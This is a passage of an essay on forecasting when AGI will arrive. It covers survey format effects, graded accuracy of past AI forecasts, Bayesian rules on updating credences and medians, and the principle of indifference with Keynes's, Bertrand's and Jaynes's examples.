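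The panellists had instead predicted what percentage of the panel, in December 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that nobody can derive probabilities from such predictions. A person could answer "30" for the slow scenario whether they were 51 or 99 per cent sure that 30 per cent of the panel would choose it. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55 per cent of the vote doesn't mean that she has a 55 per cent chance of winning.

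The two numbers are connected, but the connection depends on how the panellist expects her colleagues to answer. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, and expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 per cent to choose it if it doesn't. She should then expect a share of 0.20 × 90 + 0.80 × 10 = 26 per cent. Because the institute scores answers by their squared error, this expected share is her best answer. Under the same assumptions, an answer of 23 per cent implies a probability of only about 16 per cent. Other assumptions would give a different probability, and the survey didn't ask panellists what they assumed.

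Few people would do this sum in the middle of a long questionnaire. One superforecaster who took part said, in a public argument about the results, that the question asked for the chance that each scenario would win the most votes. He later admitted he was mistaken. Some panellists probably answered that question instead, or gave the probability of rapid progress, so even a perfect conversion formula would not recover what the group believed.

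The critic also objected to the choice of scenarios. Panellists had to pick the closest of three, so a future with hardly any progress would have counted as "slow", even though the slow scenario included AI that could do half of all freelance software jobs taking under eight hours. One of the report's writers replied that some participants thought the slow scenario had already happened, which suggests that people read the descriptions very differently.

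The institute corrected its report, which now says the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. Its researchers defended the format, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the votes and score the forecasts. One of them added that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence.

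The correction was necessary, and the defence is reasonable for a project meant to measure accuracy. The answers are still somewhat informative, because someone who thought rapid progress practically impossible would be unlikely to expect nearly a quarter of an expert panel to say it had happened. But the 23 per cent can't be compared with other groups' probabilities of AGI.

The panel's 2026 AGI question did produce a probability, but it was still a probability about the panel's verdict. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary also gives two versions of the threshold. The main text requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote refers to beating the top human performance. If AI improves gradually, it could reach those two thresholds years apart.

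### How large a shift has to be

The 2022 and 2023 researcher surveys used almost identical questions, split respondents between the two formats in the same way, and combined the answers by the same method. A flaw in the wording should affect both dates similarly, so the thirteen-year drop is much better evidence than either date. Grace and colleagues also tested the drop using only respondents who were given the fixed-probabilities version. If opinion had stayed the same, chance would produce a difference that large about once in 10,000 surveys for HLMI, and about once in 200 for full automation. The one-year change between 2016 and 2022 is too small to show that opinion changed.

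A shift between different surveys has to be far larger to be meaningful. If the 2023 survey had used only the fixed-years version, its date would have been about 2057, which would have removed nearly all of the apparent drop from 2060. With only the fixed-probabilities version, it would have been 2040, an apparent drop of twenty years.

These effects are better judged as multiples of the expected wait than in years. Changing the format doubled the wait for HLMI, and changing tasks to occupations nearly quadrupled it. As a rough rule, if two surveys use different formats, a change in the wait of less than a factor of two doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. If one survey's question is about tasks and the other's is about occupations, even a threefold or fourfold change may be due to the wording.

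The change in Metaculus users' forecasts easily passes this test, because their expected wait for the same general system fell from about fifty years in 2020 to about four in late 2026. The 21-year difference between Müller and Bostrom's date and that of the first AI Impacts survey does not pass, because the wait grew only from 27 years to 45. The LEAP experts' overall median of about 2057 also does not show that experts have grown more cautious since researchers gave 2047. The wait is about 31 years instead of 24, but the two figures come from different people answering about different milestones in different formats.

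## How accurate have the forecasts been, and does their drift count against them?

Forecasters don't agree on whether AGI has arrived, and most of the dates they gave for it are still ahead, so nobody can score the AGI forecasts as a set. But many of the same people have forecast test scores, revenues and particular feats, and enough of those forecasts have passed their dates to judge how accurate they were. Forecasts of test scores also leave less room for argument over wording than forecasts about "every task" or "every occupation".

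### The milestones from 2016

The researchers who answered Grace's 2016 survey also gave dates for 32 narrower feats, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. In 2023, Alexander graded their median dates in *Through a Glass Darkly*. AI had achieved six feats earlier than expected, and six were late. The median dates were exactly right for poker (2019) and high-school history essays (2023). Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90 per cent intervals: AI still couldn't beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*.

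Of the 11 feats with median dates up to 2023, AI had achieved five by then, close to the half that good calibration would produce. This is a fairer test than the count of six early and six late, which includes feats with later median dates. In 2023, a feat with a median date of 2026 could count as early but not yet as late.

The 2022 survey repeated the list, and this time the researchers forecast badly. Nine feats came earlier than they expected and none came later. Eight of the nine fell outside their 90 per cent intervals. Some had happened before the survey began, including the poker win, which the researchers expected in 2027. ChatGPT achieved five more within months, which they had expected to take between four and ten years. The order they predicted was almost unrelated to the order in which AI achieved the feats (a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2).

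Alexander suspects that people who have no real model of a problem choose a wait that sounds reasonable. In both surveys, respondents predicted that AI would manage the easy-sounding tasks in about three years, the moderately hard ones in five to ten, and the hardest in about fifty. Those waits were about right in 2016 but much too long by 2022. If he is right, the accuracy of the 2016 forecasts owed a lot to luck.

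### Benchmarks and revenue

So far, 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament have known answers. Four of those 38 concern AI: the best scores on three benchmarks, and a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given the four outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. For the olympiad gold, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent.

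The same advances in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so the outcomes are closer to one observation than to four. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts, and both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture. But individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

A group with a strong interest in AI did better over a single year. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey that was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents. Most had only a few years' experience in AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

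| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

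While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath score to 24 per cent and the SWE-bench score to 71.7 per cent. This made forecasting easier for respondents who answered late. Even so, the median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, a little too high on one, and far off only on Cybench.

The respondents did worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. The respondents also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Forecasters in an earlier Metaculus contest also erred in both directions. They underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in research publications,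 according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy.

Todd compared how several groups' forecasts had fared over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. He thinks it would have worked well to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

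Todd's own forecasts include one of the largest misses. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030, higher than most of his fellow LEAP panellists predicted. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. The 421 respondents had correctly forecast 40 per cent for 2025 more than six months before Todd's prediction.

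The panel also misjudged LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. Todd's forecast of 23 per cent by the end of 2026 was well above average, but AI scored 53 per cent at the end of 2025. Even forecasts from the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters started at 60 per cent for 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

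Todd traces his errors to two habits. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also read benchmark scores as if each percentage point were equally hard to gain. Near the bottom of the scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large an advance as one from 10 to 20, so a model that has just doubled its score to 4 per cent is further along than it looks. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment.

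### Forecasts that came too early

Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks that as a miss, along with Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. By September 2026 the site had settled five forecasts, and only the one about an olympiad gold medal had come true.

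The site's score of one in five looks far worse than Todd's verdict on company leaders, partly because a prediction that comes true nine months late is a complete miss on the site but a near miss for Todd. The site also picks predictions that attracted a lot of attention, which cautious forecasts rarely do. Five cases chosen that way can show that famous people sometimes name dates far too early, but not how often.

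The scenario *AI 2027* can be checked more precisely because it contains so many dated numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared how fast each quantity had moved with the pace the scenario predicted, and estimated that overall progress was at about 65 per cent of that pace. A preliminary update in July raised the estimate to about 75 per cent, and in August Lifland and colleagues estimated 70 to 90 per cent.

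The average covers very different results. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were forecast to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario, but its valuation reached $500 billion months later than forecast. The length of coding tasks that AI could handle grew at 1.04 times the pace implied by the forecasters' model, but at 0.66 times the pace they had published, because their graph contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75 to 84 per cent in February, not 65, though the two forecasters consider that a worse guide.

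The forecasters were grading their own work, but the result was hardly self-serving, since it showed progress running behind their scenario. A pace below 1 doesn't show that they were overconfident, either. As Todd points out, *AI 2027* described the course of events they considered most likely, and their median dates were later. Someone whose most likely date is earlier than her median should expect events to run slower than her most likely scenario more often than not.

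In February the forecasters judged one important quantity, AI's contribution to AI research, to be behind the scenario's schedule. By November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of schedule.

### A famous open problem

The biggest miss was in mathematics. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to take about thirty years, until 2054, to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, 21 months after the survey. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

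The 2016 survey included a lower bar, proving new theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal. Researchers in that survey forecast 2066, and those in the 2022 survey forecast 2037. This was one of the few feats whose date moved much earlier between the two surveys, but even the 2022 forecast was too late.

Other groups did better, though few did well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that the median expert gave AI a 10 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. Todd put the chance at 7 per cent by the end of 2027. On the 2020 Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, 230 forecasters put the chance at 38 per cent in late 2025. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make this kind of progress, but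 the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

The LEAP experts' 10 per cent forecast is weak evidence alone, but it is stronger alongside FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the olympiad, where the same kinds of forecasters also guessed too low. This may be partly because they assumed, as Todd admits he did, that there was a large gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

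### Whether skill on benchmarks carries over to AGI dates

Epoch AI found that, among the 421 respondents, those who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. If the first group had been more accurate, that would have been a reason to believe the earlier dates. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks to humanity, including the risk from AI.

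The evidence is weak in both cases. Ninety per cent of the 421 expected HLMI by 2040, so the comparison was mostly between people with short timelines and those with slightly longer ones. The tournament's result concerns catastrophes, and someone can expect AGI soon without expecting it to cause one.

Benchmark scores may also never settle the matter. Erdil and Lifland disagree by many years about when full automation will arrive, and Epoch AI notes that much of their disagreement is over how closely benchmarks track progress towards it. A forecaster who expects rapid gains on tests but slow gains in useful work could predict the test scores perfectly and still be entirely wrong about the work. Revenue is a better measure of usefulness, and forecasters underestimated that too. This is evidence against the view that AI has improved only on tests, though a company can earn tens of billions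 of dollars long before its products can replace most workers.

So a forecaster who underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, in revenue and in mathematics has some reason to bring her AGI date forward. How far she should move it depends on why she was wrong. If she assumed that the trend would slow down, she probably made the same assumption in her AGI forecast. She should also avoid correcting for the same error twice. The LEAP panel gave its median of 2050 in April and May 2026, when its members could already see that several of their earlier forecasts had been too low, and they may have allowed for that.

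### Why nobody can expect to raise her own estimate

Twenty years ago, sceptical computer scientists said there would be plenty of warning before AI took over the world. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls them saying that the time to panic would come with signs such as AI solving Millennium problems. He is impatient with colleagues who have now seen that sign and say they will wait for the next one.

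If a forecaster says in advance that seeing a certain sign would raise her credence, not seeing it has to lower her credence. The two possible changes, each weighted by its probability, must balance.

Take a forecaster who gives AGI, on some fixed definition, a 20 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2036. Next year she will learn whether an AI system can run a large research project from start to finish without human help. She thinks this has a 25 per cent chance of succeeding, and that success would raise her credence to 50 per cent. Imagine a thousand equally likely futures that match her beliefs:

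| Result next year | Futures with AGI by 2036 | Futures without | Total | Her credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 125 | 125 | 250 | 50% |
| Failure | 75 | 675 | 750 | 10% |
| Either | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% (today) |

If the project fails, her credence must fall to 10 per cent. AGI arrives in 200 of the futures, and 125 of those are in the top row, which leaves 75 among the 750 futures in which the project fails. Her average credence next year, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, will be 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10 = 20 per cent, the same as today.

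This works for any evidence. Write H for "AGI arrives by 2036", E for the result she might see, and P(H given E) for the probability of H once she has seen E. Every future with H in it either contains E or doesn't, so

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E).

The left side is her credence now, and the right side is the average of the credences she might hold later. With more than two possible results, the right side has more terms but still adds up to her current credence.

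The argument assumes that when she gets new evidence, she adopts the probability she had already assigned to H given that evidence, that she doesn't forget anything, and that H keeps the same meaning. It doesn't assume that 20 per cent is a sensible figure, so someone with absurd beliefs can obey the rule perfectly.

If she expected her forecast to average 30 per cent next year, she would have no reason to wait to raise it. The ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives would be worth 20 cents to her today, even though she already expected to value it at 30 cents in a year.

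Only the average of her possible future credences has to equal her current one. In the example, there is a three in four chance that the result lowers her credence by 10 points and a one in four chance that it raises it by 30, so the average change is zero. She can be fairly confident that the next change will be a small fall and still have no reason to lower her credence now.

### Why the median moves later when nothing happens

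The rule applies to the probability a forecaster gives a fixed statement such as "AGI by 2036", but not to the median year, which even a perfectly rational forecaster can expect to move.

The invented forecaster gave AGI a 10 per cent chance by the end of 2028, 50 per cent by 2036 and 80 per cent by 2080. If 2028 ends without AGI and she has learned nothing else, she drops the 10 points for those two years, as in the earlier Metaculus calculation. Half of the remaining 90 points is 45, so her new median is the year by which she had originally given a 55 per cent chance. She had spread 30 points evenly over the 44 years from 2037 to 2080, so the extra five points take a little over seven years and her median moves from 2036 to 2044.

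Her median has moved eight years later in two years, with no bad news about AI. Her credence in AGI by 2036 has fallen much less, from 50 per cent to 40/90, or about 44 per cent. In 2026 she gave a 10 per cent chance that AGI would have arrived by now, which would have raised that credence to 100 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance that it would not, which would lower it to about 44. The weighted average of the two is 50 per cent. She could have said in 2026 that her median would very probably move later, and she would still have been right not to move it then.

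Charles Platt's old joke is that forecasts always seem to put human-level AI about thirty years away. Alexander found a milder drift in the AI Impacts surveys, where the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later between 2016 and 2022. He compares this with an ideal in which forecasters give the same year whenever they are asked, unless they have new information. But the fact that a milestone hasn't arrived yet is new information. In the extreme case, a forecaster who thinks AGI has the same 2.3 per cent chance of arriving each year will always put her median about thirty years ahead, without being inconsistent.

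A forecast date that stays the same therefore suggests that some encouraging news has offset the years without AGI. Researchers moved their HLMI date by only one year between 2016 and 2022, though we would expect six years without such news to push it somewhat later.

### What a run of earlier dates shows

Most groups have brought their dates forward since 2020, some several times, and both critics and enthusiasts think this is significant. If forecasters keep revising in the same direction, perhaps they should have anticipated the later changes and included them in their first forecast.

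Suppose a forecaster's yearly revisions are equally likely to raise or lower her credence. Six rises in a row would then happen once in 64 tries, which is rare enough to be suspicious. The most likely fault is that she takes in evidence too slowly, so each piece of news keeps moving her forecast for years. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found a similar pattern in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, where people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Solving a Millennium problem is strong evidence about something, so people may still be adjusting to it well into 2027.

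If forecasters were instead overreacting to weak evidence, their forecasts should move and later reverse. Alexander describes this happening to the Metaculus date for weakly general AI, which fell from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI's GPT-3, climbed most of the way back for no clear reason, and fell sharply again in April 2022. Many users attributed the last fall to a Google paper showing that larger language models kept improving as expected. One forecaster defended it by saying that even predictable results remove uncertainty. That justifies some movement, since anyone who had thought the trend 80 per cent likely to continue should move their date a little when it does. But a drop of many years suggests that they hadn't thought much about the trend beforehand.

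However, a rational forecaster would also go through a long run of rises if AGI really were close. If it does arrive by 2036, a forecaster who starts at 20 per cent has to reach 100. Her chance of ever reaching 80 per cent is at most one in four, since a larger chance would by itself make her average future credence higher than 20, but one in four is not remote. So an observer in 2026 who sees that she has gone from 20 to 80 can't tell from the run alone whether she was slow to update or whether she was reasonable and the evidence has favoured AGI.

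Adding more forecasters gives less evidence about how well people revise than it might seem, because AI researchers, superforecasters and Metaculus users all saw the same models appear. If a thousand people watch one coin land heads and all raise their estimates of heads, their agreement is not a thousand pieces of evidence, because they all saw the same toss. Some of the movement in the forecasts also comes from changes in who answers, and the rule about expected credence applies to one person's beliefs about one statement.

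Kokotajlo, in a comment that Alexander quotes, says that people often change their forecasts because a striking event prompts them to think the arguments through again. The derivation leaves this out because it assumes that a forecaster has already worked out what her evidence implies, which nobody has. Even so, she shouldn't be able to predict which way more thinking would change her forecast. If she can, she has already done part of the thinking and can change her forecast now.

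Kokotajlo's own group at least tried to follow this principle. Its dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, and it subtitled its April forecast "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The November forecast then moved the dates much earlier still. Two changes of direction are too few to test whether the group succeeded.

### A test for excess movement

Economists can check revisions without knowing what evidence prompted them. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) starts from the idea that someone who changes her mind a lot should, on average, end up knowing a lot more.

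They measure *movement* by adding up the squared changes in credence. They measure *uncertainty* as the credence times one minus the credence, which is greatest at 50 per cent and zero at 0 or 100 per cent. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

For example, the forecaster at 20 per cent has a 25 per cent chance of rising by 0.3 and a 75 per cent chance of falling by 0.1, so her expected squared movement is 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.03. Her uncertainty today is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Next year it will be 0.25 if her credence is 50 per cent and 0.09 if it is 10 per cent, which averages 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.09 = 0.13. Her uncertainty is therefore expected to fall by 0.03, the same as her expected squared movement. By the time she learns whether AGI arrived by 2036, her expected total squared movement is 0.16, regardless of how the evidence reaches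 her.

A forecaster who keeps swinging between 30 and 70 per cent changes her beliefs a lot without becoming more certain, and over enough questions the test will detect this. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their beliefs moved 20 per cent more than they should have, and people who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on a large sports-betting market passed the test once the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

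Nobody seems to have applied the test to AGI forecasts, and the best-known histories would be difficult to use because most of them record a date rather than a probability. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a sequence of expected values, however much it swings, cannot show irrationality without information about how uncertain the forecaster was at each point. A median date raises much the same problem. In the invented forecast above, a change of five percentage points moved the date by seven years, so the Metaculus swing of two decades may reflect a smaller change of opinion than it appears to.

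Where Metaculus gives quartiles as well as a median, a rough calculation is possible. In early 2025 the community gave a 50 per cent chance that its general system would arrive by April 2030. Interpolating between the later quartiles and medians gives about 32 per cent around June 2026 and 45 per cent in the second half of the year. The movement is 0.18² + 0.13², or about 0.05. That is not suspicious in a single case, even though uncertainty has hardly fallen. For a forecaster who starts at 50 per cent, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a total above 2.07 has less than a 5 per cent chance, and their simulations suggest that the true cut-off is nearer 1.31. Three readings miss most of the community's daily changes, but the total would have to be more than twenty times as large to count against the community's forecasts.

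A better test would use the many smaller questions about AI that have already resolved. Metaculus had 56 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI by 2023, and there must be many more now. Pooling their forecast histories could show whether people who forecast AI change their minds too much. It would be less useful for checking the complaint that their forecasts keep moving in one direction, because it mainly detects beliefs that drift back towards 50 per cent. Augenblick and Rabin say that other tests are better at finding drift towards a particular answer, and those also need many questions with separate evidence.

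## Does "I don't know" mean 50 per cent?

Scott Alexander, the blogger who graded the 2016 survey's milestones, thinks that a person with no idea whether a statement is true should give it a 50 per cent probability. His example in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) is the question "are bloxors greeblic?", which uses made-up words. He argues that anybody who gives a different number has to make a specific case for it, because uncertainty alone doesn't justify one.

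The argument rests on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when one has no reason to choose between them. Suppose a reader gives "bloxors are greeblic" a probability of 30 per cent. If someone then coins the word "ungreeblic" for whatever isn't greeblic and asks whether bloxors are ungreeblic, she knows as little as before, so she should answer 30 per cent again. But exactly one of the two statements is true, so her answers have to add up to 100 per cent, and they can be equal only if each is 50 per cent.

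Alexander was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology and that existential risk from AI is one distant possibility among many. Alexander calls the step from "we have no idea" to "it'll be fine" a fallacy, and says people made the same mistake about AI timelines for years. His 50 per cent is a good answer to that mistake, because someone who thinks AGI isn't coming soon needs a reason other than that nobody can know when it will come.

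There is also a practical argument for 50 per cent. In a review of the site's AI forecasts, Metaculus staff advise, "If you have no idea, you really should predict 50%." They measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens, while any other forecast risks a worse score. A forecast of 30 per cent, for example, scores 0.09 if the answer is no but 0.49 if it is yes.

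### Asking about a second date

A person who answers 50 per cent for every date because she doesn't know when AGI will arrive is implying strong opinions about its timing. Suppose she gives a 50 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and the same chance by the end of 2040. The chance by 2040 is the chance by 2030 plus the chance of arrival from 2031 to 2040, so she has given those ten years no chance at all. If she also answers 50 per cent for midnight tonight and for the end of 2100, her answers imply that AGI will arrive either today or not this century.

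She probably doesn't hold these probabilities. If asked directly whether AGI will arrive between 2031 and 2040, she would say 50 per cent again, not zero. On the betting interpretation, she would pay 50 cents for each of three tickets. One pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2030, another if it arrives from 2031 to 2040, and the third if it arrives later or never. She would spend $1.50 and get back $1, because exactly one ticket will pay.

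She now also gets a worse Brier score than if she had said one third for each period. Whichever period turns out to be right, three forecasts of 50 per cent score 0.75 in total, while three forecasts of one third score (2/3)² + 2 × (1/3)², or about 0.67, and lower is better. The advice to say 50 per cent therefore fails for a set of connected questions, although it works for a single one.

One third each is at least consistent, but it depends on her having divided the future into three. Philosophers call such a division a *partition*, and she could have chosen many others:

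| Periods given equal probability | AGI by 2030 (%) | AGI by 2040 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030; later or never | 50 | – |
| By 2030; 2031–2040; later or never | 33 | 67 |
| By 2030; 2031–2040; after 2040; never | 25 | 50 |
| By 2030; each decade to 2100; later or never | 11 | 22 |

The essay *On Having No Clue* explains why this is hard to fix. To justify one partition, she would need a reason to think its parts are equally likely. But the partition was supposed to establish that, so the argument is circular.

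One reader of that essay objects that splitting an option in two adds information, which can change the odds. That is sometimes true, as when you learn that what you took for a coin is a three-sided die with the same mark on two faces. But dividing "later than 2030" into decades teaches you nothing about AI, so it gives you no reason to change your forecast.

Alexander himself raises this problem against Cowen, using the example of a hundred-mile alien starship approaching Earth. If somebody lists a hundred things the ship might do, and only one of them kills everyone, he writes, the chance of extinction isn't therefore 1 per cent, because the scenarios needn't be equally specific or equally likely. For the same reason, listing two possible outcomes doesn't make each one 50 per cent likely.

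### Equal weight over years, multiples or rates

Agreeing on the range of possible dates doesn't remove the problem. Suppose someone is sure that AGI will take between one and a hundred years from the end of 2026, but has no other opinion about when it will arrive. She could treat every year in that range as equally likely, which gives a 9 in 99 chance, or about 9 per cent, that AGI arrives by the end of 2036.

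She could instead spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of the wait, so that a wait of one to ten years is as likely as one of ten to a hundred. This puts the chance by 2036 at 50 per cent.

Or she could treat all hazard rates as equally likely, where the hazard rate is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already. If the rate is constant, the average wait is one divided by the rate, so waits of one to a hundred years correspond to rates of 100 per cent down to 1 per cent. For a rate *h*, the chance of no AGI in *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Averaged equally over all those rates, this is 0.99ⁿ/(*n* + 1), which is about 0.08 for ten years, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 92 per cent.

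| Equal weight over | By 2030 (%) | By 2036 (%) | By 2050 (%) | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 3 | 9 | 23 | 2077 |
| Logarithm of the wait | 30 | 50 | 69 | 2036 |
| Hazard rates | 81 | 92 | 97 | 2027 |

The last row doesn't keep strictly to the range, because even a low rate leaves some chance of AGI in the first year and a high rate is only an average. This makes little difference. If she instead gives equal weight to every value of one divided by the wait itself, which does keep to the range, the figure for 2036 is 91 per cent.

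The three rows are equally good as expressions of having no opinion, yet their medians are fifty years apart. The rates in the last row look far too high given that AI research has gone on for seventy years without producing AGI, and a prior built from that history would lower them. But that prior would use evidence, so it would no longer express having no opinion.

### The classical paradoxes

The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle of indifference and collected many of the arguments against it in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). In one example, someone knows nothing about the colour of a book. If the principle gives "this book is red" a probability of one half, it must give the same to "this book is black" and "this book is blue", but three mutually exclusive possibilities can't each have a probability of one half. In another, the principle makes a man of unknown nationality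 as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. That makes him twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France, but applying the principle directly to the British Isles and France makes the two equally likely.

Keynes describes a conflict similar to the one between waits and rates. If we know only that a substance's specific volume lies between 1 and 3, it seems as likely to be below 2 as above. Its density is one divided by its specific volume, so it lies between 1/3 and 1, and seems as likely to be below the midpoint of 2/3 as above. But a density of 2/3 means a specific volume of 1.5, so the volume also seems as likely to be below 1.5 as above. Both can be right only if the volume has no chance of lying between 1.5 and 2.

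Schwarz introduces the problem in *Simplicity and indifference* with its best-known modern example, Bas van Fraassen's cube factory. The factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. The chance that the next cube has a side shorter than 1 cm is 1/2 if we treat all lengths as equally likely, but 1/8 if we treat all volumes as equally likely, because a cube with 1 cm sides has one-eighth the volume of a cube with 2 cm sides.

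Keynes discusses a Victorian predecessor of the bloxors, the statement "a Platythliptic Coefficient is positive", to which the logician William Stanley Jevons had given a probability of one half. Keynes asks whether Jevons would have given the same probability to the coefficient being a perfect cube, and whether every sentence in Arabic has an even chance of being true for people who know no Arabic. He thought a sentence has no probability for somebody who doesn't understand it, because probability belongs to what the sentence means. George Boole had reached a similar conclusion earlier, and thought that 0/0, which has no definite value, represented complete ignorance better than 1/2.

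Keynes kept the principle but restricted it to alternatives that can't be split into further alternatives of the same kind. Countries qualify, as long as no country on the list contains another. The rule excludes a statement and its denial, because the denial of "this book is red" covers black, blue and every other colour. The denial of "AGI will arrive by 2036" likewise covers every later year as well as "never", so Keynes's rule doesn't give each a probability of one half merely because there are two of them.

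Another of Keynes's examples concerns how much we can learn from experience. Two cards from different packs lie face down, and one turns out to be black. If we treat the four arrangements of red and black as equally likely, the other card is black with probability 1/2. If we treat the three possible totals (zero, one or two black cards) as equally likely, the probability is 2/3, because we are twice as likely to turn up a black card when both are black as when only one is. Keynes favoured the arrangements, since a mixed pair can come about in two ways. For AGI, the equivalent choice determines whether a year without it should change the forecast for the next. We have to apply the principle before we see the evidence, so we can't rely on the evidence to correct a bad choice.

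### Jaynes and the tossed straws

The physicist Edwin Jaynes made the most ambitious attempt to save the principle, using a problem that the mathematician Joseph Bertrand had published in 1889. Someone draws a chord at random across a circle. What is the chance that it is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? The answer is 1/2 if all distances from the chord to the centre are equally likely, 1/3 if all positions of its ends on the circumference are equally likely, and 1/4 if all positions of its midpoint inside the circle are equally likely.

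Most textbooks concluded that the question was badly posed. Jaynes (1973) argued in *The Well-Posed Problem* that what the question leaves out can determine the answer. He imagined somebody tossing long straws onto a circle drawn on the floor. Bertrand didn't specify the circle's size or position, so a definite answer can't depend on either. This rules out 1/3, because if the ends of the chords fall evenly around one circle, they won't do so around a smaller circle inside it. It also rules out 1/4, because if the midpoints fall evenly over one circle, they won't do so over another slightly to its left. The only answer left is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague then threw broom straws at a five-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses matched the predicted distribution.

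Drory (2015) disputes that the symmetries select a single answer. He shows that their mathematical requirements depend on how one imagines the chords being produced, and that each of Bertrand's three answers can be derived this way. If so, the experiment with straws confirmed a good description of how tossed straws land, which is knowledge about a physical process.

The same method does produce an answer for an unknown length of time. Jaynes argued that if nothing in the problem fixes the unit, someone measuring in minutes and someone measuring in seconds should use the same distribution. That requires equal weight on every doubling of the wait, as in the logarithmic row of the table above. The resulting 50 per cent by 2036 would look like a discovery, even though it follows from the weighting.

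But the 50 per cent depends on assuming a range of one to a hundred years. Without limits there are infinitely many doublings, and no way to divide 100 per cent equally among them. With a range of one year to ten thousand, the median wait becomes a hundred years, and with one day to a hundred years, it is about six months. She has to choose the limits herself, because the symmetry doesn't determine them.

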